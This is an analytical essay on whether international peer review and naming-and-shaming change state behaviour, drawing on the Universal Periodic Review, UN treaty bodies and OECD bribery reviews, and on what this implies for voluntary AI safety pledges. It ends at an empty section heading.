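# Does international peer review change what states do? The evidence and what it implies for AI pledges

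## What reputational enforcement is and why AI pledges depend on it

Reputational enforcement means holding an actor to a promise through the damage that public criticism does to it, without legal penalties. Governments have relied on it for decades in fields where they refuse to let anyone compel them, such as human rights, foreign bribery, economic policy and greenhouse gas emissions. A government makes a promise, other governments or outside specialists check whether it kept the promise, and they usually publish what they find. If the government then changes its behavior, it does so because the criticism embarrassed it or because it feared how voters, allies or lenders would react.

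Much of what states and AI companies have agreed about safety also depends on reputational enforcement. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text on controls and audits that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. The developers among them promised to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate", to support independent evaluation of their models. The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened in Scotland. They do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the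 Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

None of the three sets a penalty for breaking it. In the White House text the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that vets foreign investment, objected to both words in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He said a government lawyer would strike them from a binding agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken them. The same objection applies to enforcement by reputation, since critics also need a promise definite enough to show that a company has broken it. In early December the companies supplied some dates. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is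 no deadline for the auditors to finish. Critics will therefore be able to fault a company for failing to hire an auditor on time, but not for a late audit.

### Reviewing a promise and condemning a breach

Four terms recur in the literature, and people often use them loosely. Under pledge and review, each party sets its own commitment and others periodically examine whether the party kept it. In peer review, states examine another state's conduct, and the review usually ends in published recommendations. In expert review, independent specialists or an organisation's staff do the examining instead. Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a violator and condemning its conduct, inside or outside a formal review.

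To see how they differ, suppose a government promises that every frontier model built on its territory will go through safety tests before release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Under pledge and review, each government drafts its own pledge, including what counts as a test and which models count as frontier. Every two years, say, the other parties meet to ask whether it did what it wrote. They can object if a model was released with no tests at all, but they have much less basis for objecting if the pledge was weak from the start, because a government that promised an afternoon of testing and delivered it has kept its word. Critics can still attack the pledge itself. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacks teeth.

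If the parties choose peer review, officials from two other governments might read the test records, visit the regulator, question its staff in front of the other delegations and then publish recommendations. These examiners know from experience how a ministry works and where it hides things. Their governments also have trade deals and alliances to protect, and will later be reviewed themselves.

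Under expert review, the same records would go to engineers who can judge whether the tests would have caught anything dangerous. The engineers are more believable because they have no alliance to protect. But they can't withhold aid or apply diplomatic pressure, so a minister risks less by ignoring them than by ignoring an ally.

Naming and shaming needs no procedure. A newspaper or a rival government can announce that a particular developer released a particular model without testing it, and that the developer's government did nothing. It can do this the morning after the release, years before any scheduled review, and on much thinner evidence than a review would use.

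A single regime can combine all of these designs. Pledge and review determines who writes the promise, peer and expert review differ in who checks it, and naming and shaming is one way people use the result.

Many officials who run peer reviews would also dislike the word "enforcement". Pagani's *Peer Review*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the practice by its ultimate goal, which is to help the reviewed state improve its policies and comply with agreed standards. Comley (2019), in *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, goes further, arguing that lasting reviews focus on mutual learning and support because peer pressure rarely works on a government unless someone can convince it that the policy is in its national interest. If Comley is right, a review system designed mainly to embarrass its members relies on the weakest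 tool available.

### What criticism can cost a government

Embarrassment alone is hard to measure, and governments can easily get over it. Most explanations of why criticism might work therefore depend on someone who reads it and can then make things harder for the government.

The nearest such people are campaigners and opposition politicians at home. A report from an international body gives them an official list of failings that they did not have to compile themselves and that a minister cannot easily dismiss as partisan. For example, a month before an election, an opposition leader might read out in parliament what a UN committee found in the country's prisons. This only works where voters care about the subject and the press is free to report it.

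A state's reputation also matters with the governments it depends on for arms, aid or diplomatic support. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, borrow the term "dependence network" for these partners, with whom a break would be damaging. Their criticism can create pressure without an explicit threat. If a government buys its fighter aircraft from an ally, and that ally criticises its treatment of journalists, the government can infer that its next order might be at risk.

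Lenders and investors can use criticism of a government to help decide where to put their money. Terman and Voeten cite earlier research on the UN Human Rights Commission, which the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006. A condemnation by the Commission showed that a government had a poor record and too few friends to stop the vote, and multilateral lenders used it as a signal. A development bank that was undecided about a road loan, for example, might shelve it after a condemnation. Blacklists aimed at a country's banks apply financial pressure more directly, though how much damage they do is an empirical question.

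Finally, a poor review can embarrass officials personally. Reviews repeatedly bring together the same few dozen people, who come to know one another. A prosecutor who travels to Paris every three months and has to tell colleagues from forty countries that her ministry has again opened no bribery cases will want something better to report next time. But she may not be able to get it, since the people who control her budget may never have attended a meeting.

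All four routes depend on the breach coming to light. Roughly, they work only if the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage from exposure exceeds what the government gains by breaking its word. A mild reproach may be enough when a government gives up little by carrying out a reform, but it will probably do nothing when the gain from a breach is a lead in a strategic technology.

A company makes the same kind of calculation, although it has customers, staff and shareholders where a government has voters and allies. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that the central weakness of the White House accord is that it leaves AI companies' commercial incentives unchanged, and that they will slow down for safety only if safety failures can be made to cost them more than they gain by racing ahead.

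### Do states care what others think of them?

Scholars of international relations disagree about which of these consequences are real because they have different views of what governments want. Terman and Voeten describe three positions.

Constructivists hold that governments care about prestige and self-image as well as money and security, and want to belong to the community of respectable nations. Praise and disapproval therefore affect them directly. After enough years of both, officials may stop weighing up whether to follow a norm and take it for granted. Constructivism predicts that review will change conduct even where no loan or alliance is at stake, and that the effect will build up over repeated rounds. It also predicts that contact with respectable states will improve conduct by itself. Broadly in line with this, one cross-national study that Terman and Voeten cite found that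 contact between states inside international organisations could improve respect for human rights, even in organisations with no obvious human rights mandate. A possible objection is that governments already inclined to improve were also the ones that had this contact.

Liberal institutionalists do not need to assume that states care about approval. A government indifferent to approval may still want the next trade agreement, and its partners will want to know whether it keeps its promises before they sign. Review gives that information to those partners and to voters. The liberal institutionalist prediction is narrower than the constructivist one. Review should matter when its findings are accurate and new to someone who has a decision to make about future cooperation. A review that repeats what other governments already knew should achieve little, as should a confidential one that never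 reaches the people making those decisions. Bias is a serious defect on this account because audiences will ignore reviewers they suspect of settling scores.

Sceptics argue that governments pursue security and wealth, and that criticism is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing and commits to nothing by making it. They expect states to sign pledges freely, attend the meetings, and accept the recommendations they already meant to carry out. They also expect governments to shame selectively, criticising rivals for conduct they overlook in allies. There is a good deal of support for this last expectation, as Terman and Voeten list many studies in which factors other than actual violations drove the condemnation. But the condemnation may still have had an effect, and on this point Terman and Voeten disagree with the sceptics.

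Terman and Voeten accept nearly all of the sceptics' premises, including that states act mainly on material interest, go easy on their friends, and dismiss criticism from enemies as an attempt to smear them. But they argue that an ally who criticises in public puts a valuable relationship at risk, so the target has reason to believe the criticism is sincere and to want to repair the relationship. They studied the UN's Universal Periodic Review, where states make recommendations on one another's human rights records, and found that governments accepted recommendations from strategic partners more often than near-identical ones from other states. However, acceptance is a public statement, and Terman and Voeten acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data what happened to human rights afterwards, so a sceptic can accept the finding and still doubt that any state changed its conduct.

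Governments sometimes break promises without choosing to, though all three positions treat a broken promise as a choice. Jongen (2021), writing on the OECD's reviews of foreign bribery, lists learning alongside transparency and pressure as ways peer review might raise compliance. If a regulator has nobody who can test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, shaming it will not fill the gap, but it might learn from a visiting examiner how another country recruited someone who can.

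A single success is consistent with all of these accounts. A government might come under criticism in March for releasing models untested, and begin testing in June. It may have felt ashamed, feared for a pending trade deal, or given in to an ally. It may also have had the testing programme in its budget since the previous year. Only harder cases can distinguish between the accounts. Accurate criticism from a country with no leverage should move a government if the constructivists are right, but not if the sceptics are. Reforms that are expensive at home and that no powerful partner wants are an even harder test, and a pledge to hold back a profitable AI model could easily be one of them.

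### The existing review regimes

Six regimes come closest to what public review of AI pledges would involve. They differ most in how much control they leave to the state under review. That state can seldom stop a review, but it often has a softer way to limit the damage.

| Regime | Who reviews | How often | Published? | Can the reviewed state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review (human rights, all UN members) | Any other UN member may make recommendations | About every four and a half years | Yes | No, but it chooses which recommendations to accept and which only to note |
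| UN human rights treaty bodies (states that joined each treaty) | Committees of independent experts | Every two to five years under most treaties, often later in practice | Yes, as "concluding observations" (findings and recommendations) | No, but it can put off the review by reporting late |
| OECD Working Group on Bribery (bribery of foreign officials) | Examiners from two other member states, with OECD staff; the whole group adopts the report | In phases some years apart, with follow-up between them | Yes | No |
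| International Monetary Fund (IMF) Article IV consultations (economic policy) | IMF staff, then the Fund's Executive Board | Usually every year | Usually, with the country's consent | It can refuse publication |
| Reviews under the Paris Agreement (national climate pledges) | Technical experts, then questions from other governments | Every two years for most countries | Yes | No, but the experts may not judge whether the pledge itself is adequate |
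| Financial Action Task Force (money laundering; publishes lists of deficient countries) | Assessors from other countries, with the Task Force's staff | Full evaluation about every six years; lists updated three times a year | Yes | Not alone; members decide by consensus |

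## How to tell whether a review changed what a state did

A review changed what a state did if the state would have acted differently without it. Researchers can't observe what the state would have done, so they estimate it, usually from the same state in other years or from similar states that faced no review at the time. The simplest method skips this estimate and counts every reform that follows a recommendation as a success for the review. This leads to several kinds of error, some of which overstate the review's effect and some of which understate it.

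### Why a reform after a review proves little

A state under the Universal Periodic Review has good reason to accept recommendations it is already carrying out. *Beyond promises* (2014), by UPR Info, an NGO that tracks the process, reports that states had acted on 55 percent of accepted recommendations by mid-term, a higher share than for recommendations overall. The figure would look the same whether accepting advice in public binds governments to it or governments accept what they were going to do anyway. In *Evaluating the Implementation of UPR Recommendations*, Frazier (2011) scored nine states on the recommendations they had accepted in 2008, and noted that some governments accepted a recommendation and later claimed to have fulfilled it before it was made.

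States that cooperate with reviewers also differ in other ways from those that do not. In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2015) studied the reports that governments owe the UN Committee Against Torture, a panel of ten independent experts. The Committee received 313 of the 506 reports due between 1988 and January 2012. Governments were more likely to report if their neighbours did, if they let individuals complain to the Committee, or if they had a national human rights institution, a public body charged with promoting human rights. If torture later declined in the countries that reported, that institution, rather than the review, might be the cause. Comparing only countries with similar torture records would not solve this problem, because Creamer and Simmons found that a country's torture record did not predict whether it reported. The cooperative states seem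 to differ in commitment and administrative capacity, which are harder to measure.

*State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) finds that recommendations reflect states' records, with the worst performers attracting the most criticism. A researcher who only compares heavily criticised states with the rest will therefore find more abuse in the criticised states, and may wrongly conclude that criticism makes abuse worse. Timing can produce the opposite mistake. If criticism peaks during a crackdown that then ends for other reasons, the criticism will appear to have stopped it.

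Some reforms have a publicly documented cause. Algeria recommended that South Korea guarantee freedom of association and assembly in law, and Frazier gave South Korea full marks. The main change was that a ban on gatherings between sunset and sunrise had lapsed after the National Assembly missed the Constitutional Court's deadline for revising it. Frazier's score correctly records that the law now matched the recommendation, but it isn't evidence that the recommendation contributed to the change.

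A recommendation can also be so vague that a state can implement it without changing its policy. Frazier scored implementation as 0 for none, 1 for partial and 2 for full, and illustrated the scale with two imaginary countries. Reviewers ask the first to "consider" abolishing the death penalty and the second to abolish it. In each country, a national commission studies the question and declines to recommend abolition. The first country scores 2 and the second scores 1, although both did the same thing. A state can therefore raise its implementation rate by accepting recommendations with weak verbs such as "consider".

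Finally, much of the evidence comes from the governments themselves. Frazier chose seven of the nine countries at random but picked the Netherlands and Japan because they had documented their efforts unusually well. These are two of the three developed countries in the group, so Frazier's finding that developed countries implement more may partly reflect better documentation. According to Creamer and Simmons, the experts who read torture reports have limited means of checking them. Creamer and Simmons rated a report more highly the more shortcomings the government admitted in it, so a government that starts reporting more honestly can score higher while appearing to have become more abusive.

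### When the monitors become stricter

Outside monitors can check what states report about themselves, but the monitors' standards change over time. Researchers usually score countries from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, and on those scores human rights practices barely improved over 35 years. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) attributes this to a changing "standard of accountability", meaning that monitors came to expect more of states. They looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse, so scores could stay flat while conduct improved.

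The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala, for example, ran to 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. Coders working from such reports rated torture as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. The police may have gone back to torturing people often, or the State Department may have found and recorded more of what they did.

To separate these possibilities, Fariss treated each country's true respect for human rights in a given year as an unknown quantity, θ, which 13 separate indicators reflect imperfectly. For each indicator, the probability that a country receives a score of k or lower is

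P(score ≤ k) = F(α_k − βθ)

where F is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, β is how closely the indicator follows θ, and α_k is a threshold that rises as monitors become stricter. Take a scale on which 0 means frequent torture and a country where βθ is 0. If the threshold rises from −1 to 1 (invented values), the chance of a score of 0 goes from 27 to 73 percent, though the police treat prisoners exactly as before.

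Earlier models kept the thresholds constant over time. Fariss let them vary from year to year for the eight indicators based on annual reports, but kept them constant for five records of mass killings and executions, which scholars revise as new evidence appears. With that change, estimated average respect for human rights improved from about the late 1970s onwards. Countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture had seemed to behave worse than others in the earlier models, but now seemed to behave better. Fariss cautions that these models were not designed to show causes, so the result for ratifying countries does not prove that the treaty works.

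The correction relies on records of the most extreme violence to judge how standards changed for milder abuses, and some scholars still doubt that practices improved much. But other evidence also suggests that the reports changed. Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?* summarises work by Park, Greene and Colaresi, who found that reports became more detailed as more information became available, which doesn't necessarily mean that abuses were getting worse.

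Reviews often improve monitoring, which can make their effects on behavior harder to judge. If a review gets inspectors into a prison for the first time, recorded abuse there will probably rise even if the guards start behaving better. AI developers could face the same difficulty, since a company that improves its safety tests will find more dangerous capabilities than a careless rival.

### A worked example

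In this invented example, reviewers give a country 100 recommendations, and three years later its government has acted on 48. In a press release, this would appear as a 48 percent success rate.

A researcher then reads the government's older documents and finds that 30 of the 48 reforms were already in a plan it had adopted before the review. Similar countries that had no review in those years also made 8 of the other 18 reforms, perhaps because a regional court had ruled on the subject or a donor was paying for new training. The credible effect of the review is the remaining 10 reforms, which are a tenth of the 100 recommendations and about a fifth of the reforms in the press release.

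Ten is still only an estimate. It is too low if the government wrote its plan because it knew the review was coming, or would not have carried out the plan without the review. It is too high if some of the 10 had domestic causes that the comparison countries did not share. A new leaflet also counts as much as the end of secret detention. Even so, 10 is a much better guide than 48, and most published implementation rates are calculated without either subtraction.

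### The research designs in use

Cross-country panels do something like the second subtraction for many states at once. The researcher records each country's conduct year by year and tests whether it improves after criticism, allowing for things like wealth and war. *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner 2023) tested whether 56 repressive countries improved when a UN expert committee upheld complaints from victims. Schoner compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, and checked that the improvement had not begun before the rulings. Conduct improved slightly in the year of a ruling. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once Schoner also allowed for criticism from other sources, though data on that criticism covered fewer years and a small effect would have been hard to detect. Even with these checks,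 a panel cannot rule out that some unmeasured event caused both the criticism and the reform.

In matching, researchers pair each reviewed state with an unreviewed one that has a similar income, type of government and past record. The comparison is easy to understand, but researchers can only match on what they have measured, and no dataset records a government's willingness to reform. The Universal Periodic Review also covers every UN member, which leaves few unreviewed states to use as matches.

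A lottery avoids much of this problem. In September 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots to set the order of the first reviews, and later rounds have kept that order. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used the draw as a natural experiment, since a country's turn should have little to do with how it is behaving that year. Schmidt also simulated 10,000 lotteries to see how often chance alone would produce similar results. In review years governments granted more amnesties to opponents and put more officials on trial, but they set up fewer truth commissions, which investigate past abuses. Their overall respect for human rights did not change.

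This is stronger evidence than a panel or matching study can usually offer, but it has limits. The review year for 56 states depended on when their term on the Council ended, and some of the results weaken when Schmidt holds those states' dates fixed. The draw also decided only when each state would be reviewed, so it can show a burst of activity in the review year but can't show a slow improvement among all states that know they will be reviewed.

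In survey experiments, researchers instead show a random half of their respondents a report that a UN body has criticised their government, then ask everyone what they think of the government. Any difference in the answers comes from the report, so this is good evidence about opinion. But the experimenter guarantees that people read the criticism, which no real review can do. If, to use invented numbers, reading it raises disapproval by six percentage points but only one citizen in ten hears of it, national disapproval rises by 0.6 points. Some citizens do seem to hear about reviews, as Schmidt found that people in the reviewed state searched Google more for human rights topics. For policy to change, those who hear must still care when they vote, the government must fear losing their votes, and it must be able to fix the problem.

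In laboratory games, volunteers make pledges to one another with small sums at stake, and researchers vary whether participants can see who kept their pledges. These games can isolate the effect of one rule, such as publishing the results, far more cleanly than historical cases can. But students who might lose ten dollars and the good opinion of strangers are a poor guide to how a defence ministry would behave.

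Process tracing means reconstructing a single decision from documents, dates and testimony. Schmidt's most direct case is Israel, which in January 2013 became the first state to miss its scheduled review. After months of pressure, it attended in October, and its delegation announced that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Schmidt concludes that the timing was partly meant to earn goodwill at the review, but Israel presented the release as a confidence-building measure towards an agreement with the Palestinians. Both motives may have played a part, and only internal records could show how much each mattered.

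Interviews can reveal motives that don't appear in documents, but people who campaign or work in a review have reasons to think it matters. A campaigner for the families of Algeria's disappeared told Schoner that the government "gets angry" at UN rulings. Schoner also quotes a 2021 Al Jazeera article that reported Algeria had carried out none of the 44 decisions against it. The government may well be angry, but its anger did not lead it to comply.

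### A ladder of outcomes

Studies that seem to disagree about whether review works often measure different things. It helps to sort their results into four levels, shown here for a government that has promised safety tests for frontier AI models.

| Rung | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Officials attend the review and answer questions | Whether the government intends to do anything |
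| Accepting advice | The government agrees to require tests before release | Whether it had already planned to |
| Changing law | Parliament makes the tests compulsory | Whether anyone enforces the law |
| Changing conduct | Developers run the tests and hold back models that fail | Whether the review was the reason |

The first step, taking part in the review, is the easiest. McMahon (2012) called state participation in the first round of the Universal Periodic Review excellent, and noted that the prospect of review led many governments to examine their own records. Such behavior may be the start of reform, or it may be ritualism, which means following a review's procedures with no intention of meeting its aims.

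The widest gap is probably between law and conduct. A president can pardon a prisoner or order a prosecution within days. Torture is harder to stop, Schmidt argues, because the police and soldiers who commit it hide it from their superiors, and because some abuse comes from poor training or overloaded courts. A review that puts pressure on ministers does little about either problem. States can also change their conduct without changing the law, for instance by ceasing to execute people while keeping the death penalty. A single release of prisoners changes a state's conduct only if the police do not fill the cells again.

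## The Universal Periodic Review: procedure and implementation record

The Universal Periodic Review is the only human rights review that covers every member of the UN. Governments made 57,685 recommendations in the first two rounds, according to Shah and Sivakumaran's *The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review*. Estimates of how many first-round recommendations governments acted on range from 40 to 68 percent, and much of the difference is due to who was asked.

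### Why the UN created it

The UN Human Rights Commission had a reputation for condemning some governments and sparing others with similar records. In 2005 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, wrote that its "credibility deficit" was harming the whole UN. He wanted a Human Rights Council that would act as a "chamber of peer review". The General Assembly set up the Council in 2006, and a year later the Council agreed how the review would work, as Lane (2026) recounts in *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*.

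The new system reviews every state in turn, so states no longer choose whom to examine or need to win a vote before examining a powerful country. Reviewers can't keep an ally off the schedule, though they can still go easy on it.

The negotiators also agreed to review each state against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties it has joined and any voluntary pledges it has made. They asked reviewers to take the law of armed conflict into account as well. Singapore and Russia objected to including the treaties because expert committees already monitor them. According to Shah and Sivakumaran, Liechtenstein defended including the Declaration because it would let reviewers raise any right, however few treaties a state had joined. Including the Declaration closes the gap that weak promises leave in ordinary pledge and review.

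### One review, step by step

Before a review, the government consults the public and writes a national report. For its fourth review, in 2022, the United Kingdom held eight online consultations, though one NGO, Just Fair, complained that an invitation depended on "whether you get the tap on the shoulder". UN staff add two documents, one compiling what UN bodies have found about the country and one summarising submissions from campaigners and the national human rights institution. About a month before each review, campaigners can also brief diplomats at meetings in Geneva.

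The dialogue lasts three and a half hours. The state under review sends a delegation (the UK's had 17 people, led by a junior justice minister) and has 70 minutes to present its report and answer questions. Any other UN member may speak in the remaining time. Gianni Magazzeni, a former head of the UN's staff for the review, writes in the foreword to Lane's book that about 105 states make some 280 recommendations in an average review. That leaves each state about 80 seconds, enough to read out two or three recommendations but not to challenge an evasive answer. In the early years some governments avoided awkward questions by spending most of their own time on the opening presentation.

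The UK received 331 recommendations, compared with 35 at its first review in 2008. A government usually has three or four months to accept or note each one. Noting a recommendation is a diplomatic way of declining it, though some governments change their minds later. Denmark noted 51 in 2011 and accepted 20 of those in 2014. In the fourth round, the UK accepted 40 percent of its recommendations and "partially accepted" another 15 percent. The rules do not include partial acceptance, but several other states have also used it. After the government responds, the Council adopts the review's report at a full session, where the government can explain its answers.

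After that, the government is largely on its own until the next review, four to five years later. The UN does not score its progress. The Council encourages states to send a mid-term report, and 89 have sent at least one. Reviewers should return to the accepted recommendations at the next review, but no rule requires them to. Accepting a recommendation does not legally bind the government either, and Frazier noted in 2011 that a government that did nothing faced no consequence beyond embarrassment.

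### How many recommendations do governments carry out?

UPR Info ran the first two large studies. For *On the road to implementation* (2012), its staff contacted governments, campaigners and national human rights institutions in 66 countries about two and a half years after each country's review and asked what had happened to each recommendation. They received comments on 3,294 of the 6,542 recommendations and could score 3,134 of them. Governments had acted on 1,250 of these, or 40 percent, but had fully carried out only 391.

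The 2014 study extended the exercise to 165 countries and 11,527 recommendations. UPR Info found that governments had fully carried out 18 percent and partly carried out 30 percent, which together make the 48 percent that people usually quote. The combined figure was 55 percent for accepted recommendations and 19 percent for noted ones. Both studies looked at the first round, and the 2014 study covered many more countries, so the rise from 40 to 48 percent does not show that governments were improving.

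The 2014 study relied mostly on campaigners to judge implementation, drawing on more than 800 submissions from civil society and only 30 mid-term reports from governments. The mix also varied by country. Only campaigners replied about the United States, and nobody replied about Saudi Arabia. UPR Info warned that governments tend to report at length on what they have done while campaigners focus on what is missing, so a country's score depends partly on who replied.

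The "partly implemented" category was meant for cases where a government had taken some action but had not met the whole recommendation, but it also includes cases where sources disagreed about whether anything had been done. UPR Info scored each recommendation by averaging the claims made about it, counting a claim of full implementation as 1, partial implementation as 0.5 and no action as 0. An average from 0.33 to 0.65 counted as partial implementation, and anything higher counted as full. If a government says it has finished a prison reform and a campaign group says the reform has not started, the average is 0.5 and the reform counts as partly implemented, although neither of them claimed this. If the campaign group says the reform is half done, the average is 0.75 and the reform counts as fully implemented.

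The 2014 figure also leaves out the 8,925 recommendations that nobody commented on. If governments had done nothing about any of these, the share acted on would fall from 48 to 27 percent. That assumption is too pessimistic, since some respondents stayed silent only because they lacked staff or expertise. But the true share could be well below 48 percent if respondents found it easier to comment on recommendations that governments had acted on.

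A third study, by another NGO, the Universal Rights Group, found a much higher rate. Lane reports that it found governments in 74 countries had fully or partly carried out 68 percent of first-round recommendations. The study relied on the reports that governments wrote for their second reviews, about four years after their first, so governments had had longer to act but were also assessing their own performance. In the Asia-Pacific region, UPR Info found full implementation of 11 percent of recommendations, while the Universal Rights Group found 39 percent.

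Lane averages the two studies to get 33 percent fully and 25 percent partly implemented, reasoning that campaigners and governments probably lean in opposite directions. This is a sensible guess, but it is right only if the two biases are about the same size.

No comparable study covers many states in the second or third round. Lane expects implementation to have fallen, since the average number of recommendations per state nearly doubled, from 111 in the first round to 210 in the third. According to OpenGlobalRights' *A butterfly effect*, governments had still not met the demand for implementation as the third round began. Any worldwide average also depends on which countries it includes. In a master's thesis, *Compliance of States with The Universal Periodic Review*, Schijf (2016) found that first-round acceptance and implementation were both closely related to a state's characteristics.

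### What the recommendations ask for

Edward McMahon of the University of Vermont sorted recommendations into five types by their main verb. The table shows first-round figures for each type. The shares and acceptance rates come from Lane, and the mid-term results come from UPR Info's 2014 study.

| What it asks the state to do | Example | Share of all recommendations | Accepted | Fully or partly carried out by mid-term |
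|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek help or share information | "Seek the assistance of the international community" | 2% | 97% | 53% |
| Continue something | "Continue advancing in the fight against torture" | 14% | 95% | 64% |
| Consider a change | "Consider alternative non-custodial measures" for some migrants | 10% | 60% | 47% |
| Take general action | "Take further steps to provide access to education and healthcare" | 39% | 82% | 52% |
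| Take a specific action | "Commute all death sentences to terms of imprisonment" | 34% | 56% | 35% |

Governments accepted nearly all the recommendations to continue something, and acted on them almost twice as often as on specific recommendations. A government that already runs an anti-torture course for police officers, for example, can accept advice to continue fighting torture, keep the course going and report success. Even so, respondents reported no action on 31 percent of the recommendations to continue something. UPR Info suggests that an economic crisis or a conflict can interrupt existing policies.

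The mix of verbs can therefore change a country's score even if its effort stays the same. At the first-round rates, a government that received 20 recommendations to continue something and 80 specific ones would act on about 41 of the 100. With 50 of each, it would act on about 50. Recommendations to continue something grew from 14 percent of the total in the first round to 20 percent in the third. Lane thinks this could be a sign that governments had begun the reforms earlier reviewers asked for, but diplomats may also have become more polite.

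Recommendations to "consider" a change require very little, yet governments accepted only 60 percent of them in the first round and 51 percent in the third. McMahon and Marta Ascherio, whom Lane quotes, explain that reviewers save this soft wording for topics on which they expect the government to refuse, such as Western requests that African states decriminalise same-sex relations. Part of the difference in acceptance rates between types of recommendation therefore comes from the topic rather than the verb used.

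Specific recommendations are harder to carry out but much easier to check. UPR Info contrasts advice to "continue to improve national mechanisms for the promotion of human rights" with advice to set up a human rights unit in the justice ministry, a step that anyone can verify.

### What one government did with its reviews

These studies show little about what happens to a recommendation after a government receives it. Lane searched the public records of British ministers, Parliament and the courts for evidence of the review, and found that much of their use of it concerned other countries.

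Ministers used the review to guide foreign aid spending and to show Parliament what they were doing for human rights abroad. Lane found no record of them using it in the same way to shape policy at home. It may still have influenced domestic policy, since officials don't publish everything they read. The Scottish Government did use the review's recommendations in its human rights action plan.

In Parliament, a 12-member human rights committee did nearly all the work on the UK's own reviews, and it took up the subject only recently. Elsewhere in Parliament, members cited the reviews of foreign states, often to question ministers about foreign policy. Some members were openly hostile. After the 2012 review, one compared it to a lecture from Attila the Hun on peaceful co-existence.

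Judges in England and Wales also mostly used the reviews of other countries, as evidence of whether a person would be in danger if the government sent them back there. Lane found one case, *Al-Waheed*, that suggests the review could also help settle questions of law, but such uses are rare.

Lane concludes that the review prompts activity in all three branches of government, but that its effects on British law and practice are hard to identify. The UK is already subject to binding judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, so an advisory review may add less there than in a country with no such court.

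The UK's implementation rate is disputed. By Lane's reading of the UK government's 2014 mid-term report, the government considered 57 percent of its second-round recommendations fully implemented. The British Institute of Human Rights, drawing on 174 organisations, examined 70 percent of the same recommendations and judged that the government had met 4.5 percent of those and taken some action on another 42.5 percent. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about how much a government has to do before a recommendation counts as implemented.

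### Ritualism, and what campaigners say in reply

Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking noted that a common theme in the essays they edited on the review was ritualism, which means taking part with no intention of changing. Lane thinks the UK's record closely resembles ritualism. The government sends ministers to Geneva, answers most questions and files every voluntary report, but it has shown few clear signs of acting on the recommendations after its second and third reviews.

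A government can accept a recommendation without agreeing to change anything. In 2008, for example, Russia recommended that the UK guarantee in law that detainees have access to a lawyer immediately after detention, rather than after 48 hours. The UK accepted, but its written response mostly described existing practice. It said that immediate legal advice was "usually" available in non-terrorist cases and set out when there might be a delay. Anyone counting acceptances would still record a commitment to reform.

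Later reports follow the same pattern. In its 2020 mid-term report, the UK government wrote that its position was unchanged on 77 of its 234 third-round recommendations, without explaining why. Reviewers have raised international treaties more than any other subject in all four rounds, and the UK has still not joined two of the nine main UN human rights treaties. But it tends to "note" treaty recommendations instead of accepting them, which is open refusal rather than ritualism.

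Explanations other than ritualism also fit the British case. A government that receives 331 recommendations may be unable to keep up with them. The UK has also become less willing to accept recommendations, agreeing to 66 percent in the second round and 41 percent in the third. A government that accepted recommendations only for show would have little reason to reject more of them, since accepting them carries no penalty. Lane also blames the design of the review, which closely regulates what a state does in Geneva but hardly regulates what it does afterwards. It is unknown how common ritualism is elsewhere. Finding out would require following the same recommendation through several rounds in many countries and counting the governments that kept accepting it without acting on it.

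Campaigners answer the charge by saying that, whatever a government intends, taking part leaves a public record that other people can use. For example, nobody mentioned the French speakers of Flanders at Belgium's first review. But an association that represents them used general recommendations on minorities to lobby for the ratification of two European treaties on minority rights, according to UPR Info. It also contacted the governments that had made the recommendations. The World Coalition Against the Death Penalty asks reviewers to recommend both abolition and smaller steps such as a moratorium, so that a government that refuses abolition might still accept a smaller step.

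Kenya has more mechanisms for following up recommendations than most states. It has filed a mid-term report in each of the three completed rounds, and it is one of the few countries where Lane notes that judges have engaged with the bodies that follow up recommendations. When UPR Info assessed Kenya's first round, the government, campaigners, a UN agency and the national human rights institution all sent comments. Several groups could therefore contradict a Kenyan minister who exaggerated. That makes the official account more reliable, although it does not show that the police or prisons changed.

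Even a rejected recommendation can be useful to campaigners. In 2009 China rejected recommendations to reduce the number of crimes punishable by death, but two years later it removed 13 economic crimes from its list of 68. UPR Info suggests that governments sometimes reject recommendations in Geneva to avoid committing themselves, and then find them easier to discuss at home. They may also have been planning the reform already. UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) presents the changes in its ten country studies as direct results of the review, but Lane objects that it never proves the review caused them.

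The campaigners' argument holds only where someone is free to use the record. In a country without a free press, a campaigner may have nowhere to publish a list of broken promises. In the 2014 study, respondents reported no action on about 70 percent of recommendations on press freedom and 69 percent of those on protecting human rights defenders, compared with 48 percent of recommendations overall.

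### How far up the ladder the evidence reaches

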